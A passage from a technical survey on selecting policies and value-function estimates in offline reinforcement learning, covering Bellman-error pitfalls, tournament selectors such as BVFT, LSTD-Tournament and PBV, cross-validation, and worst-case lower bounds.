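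A practitioner can check a ranking on logged data by comparing each candidate's Bellman error with that of the zero function, which is the average squared expected reward. If no candidate's error is clearly lower, the ranking is uninformative. A lower error than the zero function's is not sufficient evidence of a good policy, particularly when rewards are rare, because the zero function's error is then tiny.

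### Bellman error and value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, make a broader objection. They studied the evaluation of one fixed policy, where the aim is a small value error, the difference Δ between a Q-function and the true Q-function of that policy. The Bellman error at one state and action is

Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′),

so errors with the same sign cancel. With γ = 0.99, a Q-function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. A Q-function that is randomly too high or too low by 1 has an average absolute Bellman error of 1 as well, although its values are a hundred times more accurate. In general, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 along the policy's own path is compatible with an average value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100.

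This cancellation does not always harm policy selection. A function that is too high by 100 everywhere still ranks the actions correctly, so its low Bellman error is not misleading. The cancellation can do harm when the error covers only part of the state space. If all the values in one region are too high by 10, the Bellman error inside the region is only 0.1, but the agent may leave a better path to go there.

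Missing transitions are a more serious problem. Fujimoto and colleagues use an environment with two states in which every reward is 0, and a log that contains only the move from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, a Q-function that assigns 9 to the first state and 10 to the second satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on this log, although both true values are 0. So does any larger pair of numbers in the same ratio. The same problem arises in the earlier example of the drug that physicians never prescribed. An auxiliary regression can't detect the inflated values because it removes noise from the logged transitions, and none of them involves that drug.

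Their experiments show how far the two errors can diverge in practice. They compared FQE with Bellman residual minimization (BRM), which adjusts the values on both sides of the equation to minimize the squared TD error. They evaluated a trained expert policy on simulated robots, using logs from either the expert or noisier versions of it. The simulator and the policy are deterministic, so double sampling is not an issue. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot, with value errors given as fractions of the average true value.

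| Source of the log | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Expert with noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Expert with noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest log, FQE's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times BRM's, but its value error was a sixth of BRM's. Ranking by Bellman error would have chosen the worse function in every row. FQE had the lower value error on every noisy log from all five robots. It fits targets that it holds fixed, whereas BRM can lower its loss by changing the targets.

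*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports this problem when choosing how to mix one-step and two-step Bellman conditions. The study first scored each candidate on its own mixture, then scored all candidates on the same conditions. It reports that ranking candidates by such a criterion may not give the same order as ranking them by value error.

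### Why TD error can work within one algorithm

The evidence on TD error looks contradictory. Validation TD error was useful for choosing among regularizers in Li and colleagues' AVTD, but it ranked candidates poorly in experiments by Paine and colleagues and by Tang and Wiens.

An appendix to Fujimoto and colleagues' paper gives part of the answer. Among value functions trained by the same algorithm, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated when both were measured on data from the policy being evaluated. They suggest that functions from one algorithm are biased in similar ways, so the bias distorts all their scores by a similar amount. The bias differs greatly between BRM and FQE. AVTD compared copies of a single algorithm, and the agents kept adding their own data to a shared buffer.

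The tasks also differed. AVTD ran on simulated physics with little or no randomness in the transitions, so the TD error was close to the Bellman error. Tang and Wiens's simulated patients respond to treatment at random. Their candidates also included networks trained for a single iteration, which had learned nothing about later rewards. The targets of such a network hardly vary, so its TD error is probably low, for the same reason that the wrong values scored better in the three-state example. The auxiliary regression would remove the effect of the random transitions, but it would not make a Q-function that does not account for distant rewards comparable with one that does.

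Most of the positive results for the newer methods also come from comparing candidates trained with the same algorithm. The 90 policies that IBES ranked on the control problems were all trained with CQL, and the Atari candidates for SBV were all trained with DQN. Neither set of results shows that Bellman error can be used to choose between algorithms.

Even within one algorithm, some settings change the equation that a Q-function is trained to satisfy. CQL subtracts a penalty at every update, so a run with a strong penalty should violate the ordinary Bellman equation even when training has gone well, and a ranking by Bellman error may favor weak penalties for that reason alone. Lowering the discount factor γ also changes the equation. It shrinks the values and their variance, so TD errors computed with each candidate's own γ favor candidates with a lower γ. Dropout rates and weight decay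 don't change the equation, so they are safer to compare by Bellman error.

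## Choosing the settings of the evaluation method itself

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and learned environment models have their own settings, which can matter as much as the training settings they are used to choose. Nie and colleagues found this with the eight versions of FQE in their sepsis task. A practitioner who tunes a training algorithm with FQE therefore has to tune FQE too, but the log doesn't contain the true returns needed to do so. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Checking FQE with another learned evaluator only adds more settings to choose.

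The need for another method to choose each evaluation method's settings ends only with a check that has no important settings, or whose settings can be chosen by ordinary validation. SBV and IBES, from the previous section, end it with a supervised regression. Importance sampling has few settings, but it is too noisy for long episodes. Most of the methods below compare finished Q-functions on held-out transitions without training another network.

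Suppose several FQE runs with different settings have each estimated the Q-function of the same policy, and the task is to select the most accurate estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that an algorithm able to learn from any function class containing the true Q-function would solve this problem, because the candidates themselves can serve as the class. FQE cannot be used this way because it also requires the class to be Bellman complete, and a small set of unrelated networks almost never is.

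### Grouping states by the candidates' predictions

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that no algorithm could learn the optimal Q-function, Q*, from a reasonable amount of data if the only assumption about the function class was that it contained Q*. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2020) introduced an algorithm that can do this when the logs have very broad coverage, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT).

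It relies on functions that are constant within groups of state-action pairs. Regression with such functions just averages the targets in each group. If the grouped functions include Q*, and the log covers every group, then Q* is the only function that equals the average of its own targets. A neural network's outputs don't fall into groups, so BVFT constructs the groups from two candidates at a time:

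1. Round the outputs of two candidates, Q₁ and Q₂, to a fixed resolution.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if Q₁ has the same rounded value on both, and Q₂ does too.
3. In each group, average the targets r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) over the logged transitions.
4. Compute the root mean squared difference between Q₁ and the average of its group. This is the projected Bellman error of Q₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with every other candidate in place of Q₂, and score Q₁ by the largest error.

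The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. If each candidate's rounded outputs take 20 values, a pair of candidates produces at most 400 groups, regardless of the number of states. Grouping by ten candidates at once would allow 20¹⁰ groups, or about ten trillion, and nearly every transition would be alone in its group.

Most pairs do not contain Q*, but this is not a problem. Q* has a low error in every comparison that includes it, and every other candidate is compared with Q* once, which reveals that candidate's error.

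The three-state example from the previous section shows how the grouping removes noise. The candidates are the true values (1, 0, 2) and the wrong values (1, 0.5, 1.5) for the start state and the two end states. Both candidates give the start state a value of 1, so all visits to it form one group, and averaging their targets removes the noise from the random outcome. The true values have a projected error of 0. The wrong values have an error of √0.125, or about 0.35, which is their correct root mean squared Bellman error. The result would be the same if the start state looked slightly different on each visit, as long as the rounded values stayed the same.

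Xie and Jiang's guarantee holds only under strong assumptions about the log. The behavior policy must take every action with some minimum probability in every state, and no transition may lead to a state that is very rare in the log. The required number of transitions also grows with 1 / (1 − γ)⁸, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 million.

### BVFT on Atari

The rounding resolution is also a setting, which Zhang and Jiang (2021) choose automatically in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the resolution is so fine that every transition has its own group, the group average is that transition's target, and the score becomes the raw TD error, which noise inflates. If the resolution is too coarse, the groups mix pairs with different values, and the error rises again. Zhang and Jiang try a range of resolutions and keep the one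 with the lowest score. In their tests, this worked about as well as the best fixed resolution chosen with hindsight.

The computation grows as m²n, where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of transitions. With 15 candidates and 50,000 transitions, it takes about 11 million simple operations per resolution, which is negligible compared with training a network. With 300 candidates, it takes 400 times as many. Zhang and Jiang warn that this growth could be prohibitive with hundreds of candidates. They suggest first comparing candidates in small groups to eliminate the weak ones, but they did not test this.

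On five Atari games, BVFT almost always ranked policies much better than raw TD error did. The policies were trained by BCQ under different settings, and selection used 50,000 transitions. BVFT had the same advantage on CartPole and Pendulum, where transitions are deterministic and TD error has no bias from noise, so removing that bias can't fully explain the advantage. Choosing the candidate with the highest average Q-value matched BVFT on Pong but failed badly on Seaquest.

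FQE matched BVFT when it had a million transitions but did much worse with fewer. BVFT reached almost the same performance with about a twentieth of the data. The comparison is rough because Zhang and Jiang had no fair way to tune FQE. They gave it the network architecture that had produced the best policy on one of the games, Asterix.

Later tests were less favorable to BVFT, which performed about the same as raw TD error in the IBES experiments and in the 2025 experiments described below. The 2025 study used only 3,200 transitions, probably too few to fill the groups, so BVFT fell back on the finest resolution.

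### Choosing FQE's settings with BVFT

BVFT as described applies to Q-functions that approximate Q*. For actor-critic methods, Zhang and Jiang replaced the maximum in the targets with the policy's own action. The resulting score, BVFT-PE, is low when a Q-function is accurate for the policy it is paired with, so researchers can use it to compare different FQE fits of the same policy.

On three simulated robot tasks, scoring the training critics with BVFT-PE did not consistently beat ranking the policies at random, because the critics were poor. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran FQE on each policy with several settings, used BVFT-PE to choose one fit per policy, and ranked the policies by the chosen fits. This ranking was about as good as the one from the best single FQE setting, or better. The return estimates were also more accurate than those from the best single setting on all three tasks,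 which suggests that different policies need different FQE settings.

This is direct evidence that a log can be used to tune FQE, but the log was large. Each FQE fit used a million transitions, and BVFT-PE used another 50,000. Zhang and Jiang note that reusing the training data for FQE could cause serious problems when data are scarce.

### LSTD-Tournament

Pai Liu and colleagues (a different Liu led the work on IBES) kept the pairwise tournament but replaced the groups with a linear model. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) represents the Q-function as a weighted sum of given features and finds the weights by solving a set of linear equations. If the features are the outputs of two candidates, and one candidate is the true Q-function, then the correct weights are 1 for that candidate and 0 for the other. Nothing needs fitting, because it is enough to check which of the two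 solutions satisfies the equations. For m candidates, this leads to the score

L(Qᵢ) = max over k of | average of Qₖ(s, a) × δᵢ |,

where δᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, π) − Qᵢ(s, a) is the TD error of candidate i, and Qᵢ(s′, π) is its value for the policy's own action in the next state. The maximum runs over all candidates, including i itself. The selector picks the candidate with the lowest score.

If Qᵢ is the true Q-function, its TD errors are noise that averages to zero for every state and action. Multiplying them by any function of the state and action keeps the average at zero, but squaring them does not.

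In the three-state example, suppose the log contains each of the four possible transitions once.

| Transition | True value | Wrong value | TD error, true | TD error, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to the end state worth 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Start to the end state worth 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Exit with reward 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Exit with reward 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

For the true function, the products with either column of values sum to 0, so its score is 0. For the wrong function, the products with the true values are −0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. The products with its own values average 0.125, so its score is the larger average, 0.25. The tournament therefore selects the true function, whereas the squared TD error was lower for the wrong one. Multiplying by the candidates' values is essential because the average TD error is 0 for both functions.

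Pai Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated return is at most

(24V³ / σ) √(log(8m / δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the largest possible return. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times for BVFT. The number σ is the smallest singular value of a two-by-two matrix computed from the true function and a rival. It is close to zero when the log can hardly distinguish them, and the bound is then useless. The theorem also assumes that one candidate is exactly right.

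### Selecting among simulators

A practitioner may also have several simulators of the same system, for example with different values for an unknown physical constant. The usual check compares each simulator's predicted next state with the logged one. The result depends on the units of the state variables, and it is biased when transitions are random. If the next state is −1 or +1 with equal chance, a simulator that reproduces this randomness has an average squared error of 2, because half its predictions miss by 2. A simulator that always predicts 0, a state that never occurs, has an error of only 1.

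Pai Liu and colleagues propose two alternatives that both use the simulators to generate the comparison functions. Let Qᵢ be the policy's Q-function in simulator i. Taking one step in simulator j and then continuing in simulator i gives what the Bellman backup of Qᵢ would be if simulator j were correct. With m simulators, each Qᵢ has m such backups.

- The regression-based selector finds the backup that best predicts the logged targets r + γQᵢ(s′, π), and scores simulator i by the mean squared difference between Qᵢ and that backup. This is SBV with m ready-made functions instead of a neural network.
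- The sign-flip selector multiplies each TD error of Qᵢ by +1 or −1, according to whether Qᵢ lies above or below a backup. It averages the products and takes the maximum over the m backups. With the correct backup, the signs stop positive and negative Bellman errors from cancelling.

Both selectors assume that one of the m candidate simulators is correct, and both need m² sets of simulated runs. With 15 simulators, 3,200 transitions and 128 runs for each value, the backups alone take about 92 million runs per policy. Pai Liu and colleagues tested the selectors with only five simulators.

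### The Hopper experiments

Earlier studies trained the candidate Q-functions with FQE, which sometimes diverges and gives little control over the candidates' quality. Pai Liu and colleagues instead made candidates by altering the Hopper simulator. One set of 15 environments varied the strength of gravity, and another varied the amount of random force on the robot. They treated one environment as the real one, drew 3,200 transitions from it, and used each selector to estimate which environment best predicted the returns of ten target policies. A selector needs only Q(s, a) and Q(s′, π) for each candidate and transition, and they computed each value by averaging 128 simulated runs.

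LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector. Other methods sometimes beat it but did very badly when a different environment was the real one. For example, comparing predicted next states failed when the noise was high. The regression-based and sign-flip selectors largely avoided that failure, but they generally did worse than LSTD-Tournament. Pai Liu and colleagues had expected them to do better because they use more information.

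Selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately. Very different candidates are easy to tell apart, and a wrong choice between very similar ones matters little because they give similar results.

In most of these tests, the behavior policy was a noisy version of one of the target policies. When Pai Liu and colleagues collected the log with a very different policy, no selector did consistently well, and LSTD-Tournament did worse than random choice in one environment.

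### When no candidate is exactly right

FQE never produces the exact Q-function, so the assumption that one candidate is correct fails in practice. BVFT's theory allows for approximate candidates, but it measures the best candidate by its largest error on any state and action, which may be large even for a good network. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) instead uses the average squared error over the logged states and actions. Its method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), changes the LSTD-Tournament score in two ways.

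The method multiplies the TD errors of Qᵢ by the difference h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ rather than by Qⱼ. The ideal multiplier would be the error of Qᵢ, because the average product would then measure the size of that error. When Qⱼ is nearly right, h is close to this ideal.

PBV also subtracts a penalty, so that the score of Qᵢ against Qⱼ is

| average of h(s, a) × δᵢ | − ¼ | average of h(s, a) × (h(s, a) − γh(s′, π)) |.

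As before, the score of Qᵢ is the maximum over its rivals. In the three-state example, the wrong function scores 0.125 − 0.031, or about 0.094, and the true one scores 0.

The penalty matters when even the best candidate has some Bellman error. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best candidate has a Bellman error of 0.1 everywhere, and a terrible rival differs from it by 100 everywhere. Without the penalty, the best candidate would score 10 in this comparison, and the tournament might reject it because its rival is so bad. The penalty is 100 × (100 − 90) / 4 = 250, so the comparison no longer counts. A rival of this kind can add at most 0.1 to the best candidate's score, however large the difference between them.

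Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

error of the selected candidate ≤ error of the best candidate + (2/κ) × Bellman error of the best candidate + a sampling term,

where the sampling term shrinks as 1/√n. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the difference between a candidate and the best one shows up in the Bellman equation on the logged data. It can be 0, as in Fujimoto and colleagues' two-state example, where the true values are both 0 and a rival assigns 9 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the penalty term on the only logged move is 9 × (9 − 0.9 × 10) = 0, so κ is 0 and there is no guarantee. The TD error of the rival is also 0, so neither PBV nor LSTD-Tournament can distinguish it from the truth.

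The bound is loose even with good data. If the log comes from the evaluated policy itself, κ can be as small as 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the selected candidate's error could then be up to 39 times that of the best candidate, not counting the sampling term.

The main advantage of PBV's guarantee over LSTD-Tournament's is for candidates that are almost the same, which are common when a practitioner tries neighboring learning rates. In the three-state example, σ is about 0.039 and falls to 0.009 if the wrong values move halfway towards the true ones. The LSTD-Tournament bound then more than quadruples, although the choice matters less. In PBV's guarantee, κ is 1 in both cases.

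A second version avoids the condition on κ by weighting each transition according to how often the evaluated policy would visit it, relative to how often it appears in the log. These weights also have to be estimated, which adds another model to select. Van der Laan and colleagues choose among estimated weights with a similar tournament, but the procedure still has settings for discarding, capping and flattening extreme weights.

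They tested both versions on the released Hopper data and on policies from the DOPE benchmark. For DOPE, the candidates were 60 FQE fits per policy and dataset that differed in network, learning rate and training length. The table shows the average absolute error of the selected return estimate. The Hopper errors are in units of return, and the DOPE errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies' returns.

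| Selector | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| PBV, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, plain | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

The normalized version, which Pai Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, rescales the multipliers to have equal variance. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it can fail if the candidates differ mainly in rare states missing from the validation data.

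All the tournaments beat squared TD error, and PBV did best on Hopper. On DOPE, which is closest to the problem of tuning FQE, the four tournaments were nearly tied, and their average error was about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Errors that large can reverse the ranking of two policies. Weighting helped when the evaluated policy had generated about a tenth of the logged data, but its effect varied elsewhere.

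### Cross-validation for one-step decisions

For problems with a single decision, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, the estimators are importance sampling, a regression model that predicts rewards, and doubly robust combinations of the two. They also have settings, such as a cap on large weights. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) ruled out cross-validation for choosing these settings, because estimating a method's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem. It proposed SLOPE, which orders the settings from the noisiest estimate to the most stable and stops when the confidence intervals no longer overlap. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that this requires an order in which the bias never falls and the confidence intervals never widen. It is often unclear how to order different types of estimator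 in this way.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that cross-validation works after all. Labels in supervised learning are noisy too, and validation succeeds because the noise averages out. An unbiased estimate of the policy's return from held-out data can play the same role. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the log at random into a training part and a validation part.
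2. Compute each candidate estimate on the training part, and an importance sampling or doubly robust estimate on the validation part. Record the squared difference.
3. Repeat for ten splits, and choose the estimator with the lowest average difference plus a margin for how much the differences vary.
4. Recompute the chosen estimate on the whole log.

The size of each part is proportional to the variance of its estimate. If the validation estimate has nine times the variance of the candidate estimate, the validation part gets 90% of the data.

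Cief and colleagues turned nine classification datasets into one-step decision problems, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. Across 90 combinations of dataset, logging policy and evaluated policy, cross-validation usually beat SLOPE and another data-driven method, PAS-IF. When cross-validation chose both the estimator and its settings, its mean squared error was about a tenth of PAS-IF's. They also found that a biased validation estimate favors candidates with a similar bias. Using one FQE fit to validate others therefore risks choosing a fit that makes the same mistakes.

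The method does not carry over easily to long episodes, and Cief and colleagues leave them to future work. If the behavior policy picks between two actions at random and the evaluated policy takes one of them 90% of the time, the variance of the importance weight is 0.64 after one decision and nearly 20,000 after 20 decisions. Averaging over more splits doesn't help, because every split reuses the same few heavily weighted episodes.

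### What a practitioner can do today

For one-step decisions with known action probabilities, cross-validation is the natural choice. For longer episodes, a practitioner can fit FQE to each shortlisted policy with several settings, use a tournament to choose one fit per policy, and rank the policies by the chosen fits. Ten policies and six settings require 60 FQE fits, but fewer training runs if some fits are checkpoints from the same run. The tournament only requires computing averages over held-out transitions, so running both PBV and LSTD-Tournament adds almost no compute.

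The methods differ in what they assume about the candidates and the log.

| Method | Assumption about the candidates | Assumption about the log |
|---|---|---|
| BVFT, BVFT-PE | One is nearly right for every state and action | Every action is reasonably common in every state |
| LSTD-Tournament | One is exactly right | It can distinguish the true function from each rival |
| PBV | One is nearly right on average | Differences from the best candidate show up in the Bellman equation |
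| Selectors for simulators | One simulator is correct | It covers what the policy would do |
| Cross-validation | At least one estimator is accurate | One-step decisions, with correct action probabilities |

The settings should vary widely, because a tournament can't improve on its best candidate. The theory also assumes that the tournament uses data that wasn't used to fit the candidates, which calls for separate sets of trajectories for training the policies, fitting FQE and running the tournament. With a small log, a practitioner may have to fit FQE on the policies' training data, as Paine and colleagues did, and keep the held-out trajectories for the tournament.

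The tournament scores can also help identify gaps in the log. If the FQE fits for one policy predict very different returns but have nearly equal scores, the log probably lacks the transitions needed to tell which fit is more accurate. Adding more FQE settings won't help, so the practitioner should either leave the policy off the shortlist or test it cautiously in the real environment.

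## When selection from fixed data fails

A ranking from a fixed log can be wrong for three reasons. The log may fit two different environments equally well, with a different candidate best in each, so no method can be sure of choosing correctly. The log may contain too few of the states and actions that the candidates would reach, which can cause methods that work elsewhere to fail. Or the practitioner may compare so many candidates on the same validation data that the winner ranks first by chance.

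### Selecting can be as hard as evaluating

Liu and colleagues, who introduced IBES, prove that choosing the best of several policies is no easier in the worst case than estimating their returns, even though choosing only requires knowing which is best. Their proof shows how to use any reliable selection method to estimate a policy's return.

Suppose a practitioner has a log, a policy π whose return lies between 0 and 1, and a selector that always returns a candidate within 0.1 of the best one. The practitioner can then find the return of π as follows:

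1. Add a new start state with two actions. One pays a fixed reward r and ends the episode. The other pays nothing and leads to the start of the original problem.
2. Create two candidates. One takes the fixed reward, so its return is r. The other enters the original problem and follows π.
3. Add transitions out of the new start state to the log. The practitioner invented this state and knows what happens there, so this requires no new experiments.
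4. Set r to 0.5 and run the selector. If it returns the fixed-reward policy, the return of π is at most 0.6. If it returns the other policy, the return of π is at least 0.4.
5. Set r to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

For example, suppose the selector returns the fixed-reward policy at r = 0.5, π at 0.25, the fixed-reward policy at 0.375 and π at 0.3125. With the selector's tolerance of 0.1, the return of π must lie between 0.2125 and 0.475. Four runs of the selector on one log have therefore estimated π's return as the midpoint, 0.344, with an error of at most about 0.13. Selection cannot need much less data than evaluation, because this procedure would then evaluate policies with less data than evaluation requires.

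Conversely, a method that estimates every candidate's return to within half the tolerance can select a candidate whose return is within the tolerance of the best. The extra data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The equivalence between selection and evaluation holds only in the worst case. If all candidates have the same return, any choice is correct, however hard they are to evaluate.

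Lower bounds on the data needed for evaluation therefore apply to selection too. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the order of A^(H−1) / ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the tolerance. With 2 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 2¹⁹ / 0.01, or about 52 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The environment used to derive the bound is a chain of states. In each state, the action that the behavior policy takes least often leads onward, and every other action leads to a dead end without reward. Only the last state gives a reward, which averages either 0.5 or 0.3. The policy π always moves onward. One of the 20 steps is the added start state, and at most one logged episode in 524,288 moves onward in all of the other 19. Telling an average of 0.5 from 0.3 takes on the order of 100 such episodes. A log of 10,000 episodes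 would almost certainly never reach the last state, so it would look the same whichever average was true. FQE would still produce an estimate for π, but only by extrapolating.

Tang and Wiens ranked policies well with 1,000 episodes from a sepsis simulator with eight actions, although the formula gives about 10¹⁹ episodes for that many actions. In their small simulator, many sequences of treatments lead to the same states, so FQE can combine steps from different episodes. In the chain, only one sequence of actions reaches the reward.

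### When coverage and the function class both look good

Better coverage removes the chain problem, but it is enough only with strong assumptions about the function class. FQE has guarantees if the log covers what the policy would do and the class is Bellman complete. Several lower bounds show that coverage can be insufficient if the class merely contains the right Q-functions.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features and that the logged data cover all d features as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, a modest sample would be enough to fit the weights in supervised learning, but evaluating a policy in offline RL can still take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

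With d = 8, each step of their environment has four ordinary states, which appear in the log, and one special state, which does not. The features make the special state's value twice that of an ordinary state, and an ordinary state's value comes from the special state one step later. An error in the estimated final reward therefore doubles at every step back. Over H = 20 steps it grows by a factor of about a million, and (d/2)ᴴ is about a trillion. The environment has only 100 states and two actions.

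The log in this example covers every feature but not every state. Wang and colleagues prove that least-squares evaluation works if the features reached one step later under the policy resemble the logged ones closely enough. Their bound on the squared error includes a product of mismatch factors, one for each step. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 grows to 6.7, and a factor of 1.5 to about 3,300.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the log covers all reachable states and actions, with a coverage ratio of at most 16 for every policy. (Dylan Foster is not the Foster of the previous paper.) The function class has only two members and always contains the Q-function of every policy. Even so, learning a good policy can take a number of transitions on the order of the cube root of the number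 of states. This kind of coverage is therefore not enough without Bellman completeness, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured.

The bound grows with the cube root of the number of states, so it is mild for some problems and prohibitive for others. Ten vital signs, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion states and a bound of about 2,000 transitions. For black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, the bound is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ transitions. The proof uses an unnatural dataset that includes states no policy can reach. A second bound covers datasets that real policies produced. For these, the data required must grow either with the cube root of the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors, or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the planning horizon.

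Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* that the number of episodes needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon when the function class is only guaranteed to contain that policy's Q-function. This holds even with complete trajectories from a single policy, two actions and good coverage. The difficulty arises when every function in the class gives the states of two patients the same values. In a large state space each state appears at most once in the log, so neither the class nor the data shows whether the two states lead to the same outcomes. The learner can do no better than pool them, as BVFT does with its groups, and the log may cover the pooled problem far worse than the original one.

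A positive result combines the assumptions of these papers. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume complete trajectories from a known behavior policy, coverage of every policy, and a linear class that contains every policy's Q-function. The required number of trajectories is then polynomial, growing as C⁵H⁷d³ / ε², where C is the coverage ratio, H the number of steps, d the number of features and ε the tolerance. With C = 2, H = 20, d = 10 and ε = 1 on returns of up to 20, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹³. Tkachuk and colleagues also know of no computationally efficient way to run the algorithm.

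| Result | What the log covers | What the class contains | Data needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No assumption | No assumption | A^(H−1) / ε² |
| Wang and colleagues | Every feature | Every policy's Q-function (linear) | (d/2)ᴴ |
| Foster and colleagues | Every reachable state and action | Every policy's Q-function | Cube root of the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | The same, with complete trajectories | The evaluated policy's Q-function | Exponential in H |
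| Tkachuk and colleagues | The same, with complete trajectories and a known behavior policy | Every policy's Q-function (linear) | Polynomial in H, d and C |

These are worst cases, so they can't be used to predict what will happen on a particular log. But they rule out a general guarantee for a selection method whose only assumptions are a flexible network and a varied log.

### Why no method can always find the best class

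The choice among several function classes has a limit of its own. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, studied it for one-step decisions with nested linear classes. For each class, they bound the loss of a pessimistic learner by the sum of two terms:

approximation error + √(d / n) × coverage term,

where d is the number of features and n the number of logged decisions. The coverage term is large if the actions of the policy used for comparison look unfamiliar in that class's features. An ideal selector would do about as well as the class with the smallest sum. They prove that no algorithm can always do this, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

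An example with two arms shows the conflict. The log contains 10,000 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.5, and no pulls of arm B. A small model class allows only reward pairs in which B's mean reward is twice A's, while a large class allows any pair. If B's true mean reward is 1, the small class leads to the correct choice, B. If it is 0, a pessimistic learner with the large class correctly chooses A. A practitioner who knew which class to use would lose almost nothing in either case. But the log is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that always picks the same arm from this log loses 0.5 in one of them.

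Held-out data cannot expose the small class's mistake, because pulls of arm B are missing from both parts of the log.

The problem becomes solvable if one of the three sources of error is removed. If every class contains the true reward function, the learner can compute a pessimistic value for each action under each class and take the action with the highest one. If the log covers every action well, ordinary held-out regression error works, although the error added by the holdout shrinks only with the fourth root of the holdout set's size. If data are unlimited, the largest class is the obvious choice. Because of this impossibility result, Lee and colleagues kept the assumption that the log covers every policy when they later designed ModBE for problems with many steps.

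### A test on Atari games

Liu and colleagues' test on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest is the most direct evidence that selection can fail on an ordinary benchmark. For each game, they sampled 1 million transitions from different stages of an online agent's training so the log would contain varied play. They used half to train candidates with CQL and the other half to choose among them.

The candidates differed in the strength of the conservative penalty (0.5, 4 or 5) and the number of gradient steps (50,000 to 1 million). Liu and colleagues divided them into an early set, with up to 500,000 steps, and a late set. They repeated the selection with five datasets and compared each method's regret with that of a random choice.

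None of the methods, including FQE and IBES, was consistently better than choosing at random. In a separate plot of 90 CQL policies, FQE's estimates showed no clear relationship with the true returns.

FQE and IBES failed in different ways. On the early Breakout candidates, IBES tended to pick policies trained for very few gradient steps. Their Q-values were still small, so their Bellman errors were small too, and probably none of the candidates was close to the optimal Q-function. IBES did better on the late candidate sets. FQE's results depended less on the candidate set but varied widely across the five datasets. Liu and colleagues also had no way to tune FQE using only the logged data, so they used a standard Atari network for it.

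### Why earlier tests looked better

FQE ranked policies well in the sepsis study and for two of the three algorithms Paine and colleagues tested. Differences in the data, the candidate policies and the training algorithm can explain much of the contrast.

The sepsis log came from random treatment choices in short episodes. Atari games usually last hundreds or thousands of steps, and the Atari log wasn't designed to cover the candidates. Poor coverage is therefore a likely cause of the failure on Atari. Liu and colleagues' experiments on CartPole and Acrobot support this explanation, because FQE did well there on large logs that covered all the candidates. But Atari also has image inputs and much larger networks, and Liu and colleagues did not vary coverage while holding these fixed.

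The Atari candidates may also have been harder to tell apart. They had all trained for at least 50,000 gradient steps, whereas some of the sepsis candidates had trained for only one iteration. Liu and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so if the candidates are similar, a large normalized regret can correspond to a small difference in game score.

The training algorithm matters because it determines how far the policies stray from the log. Paine and colleagues got good results with policies that imitate logged actions, and Zhang and Jiang successfully ranked Atari policies that also stay close to the log. The weakest CQL penalty in the Atari test may have let the policies depart considerably from the log, while a strong penalty can distort the Bellman error that IBES measures.

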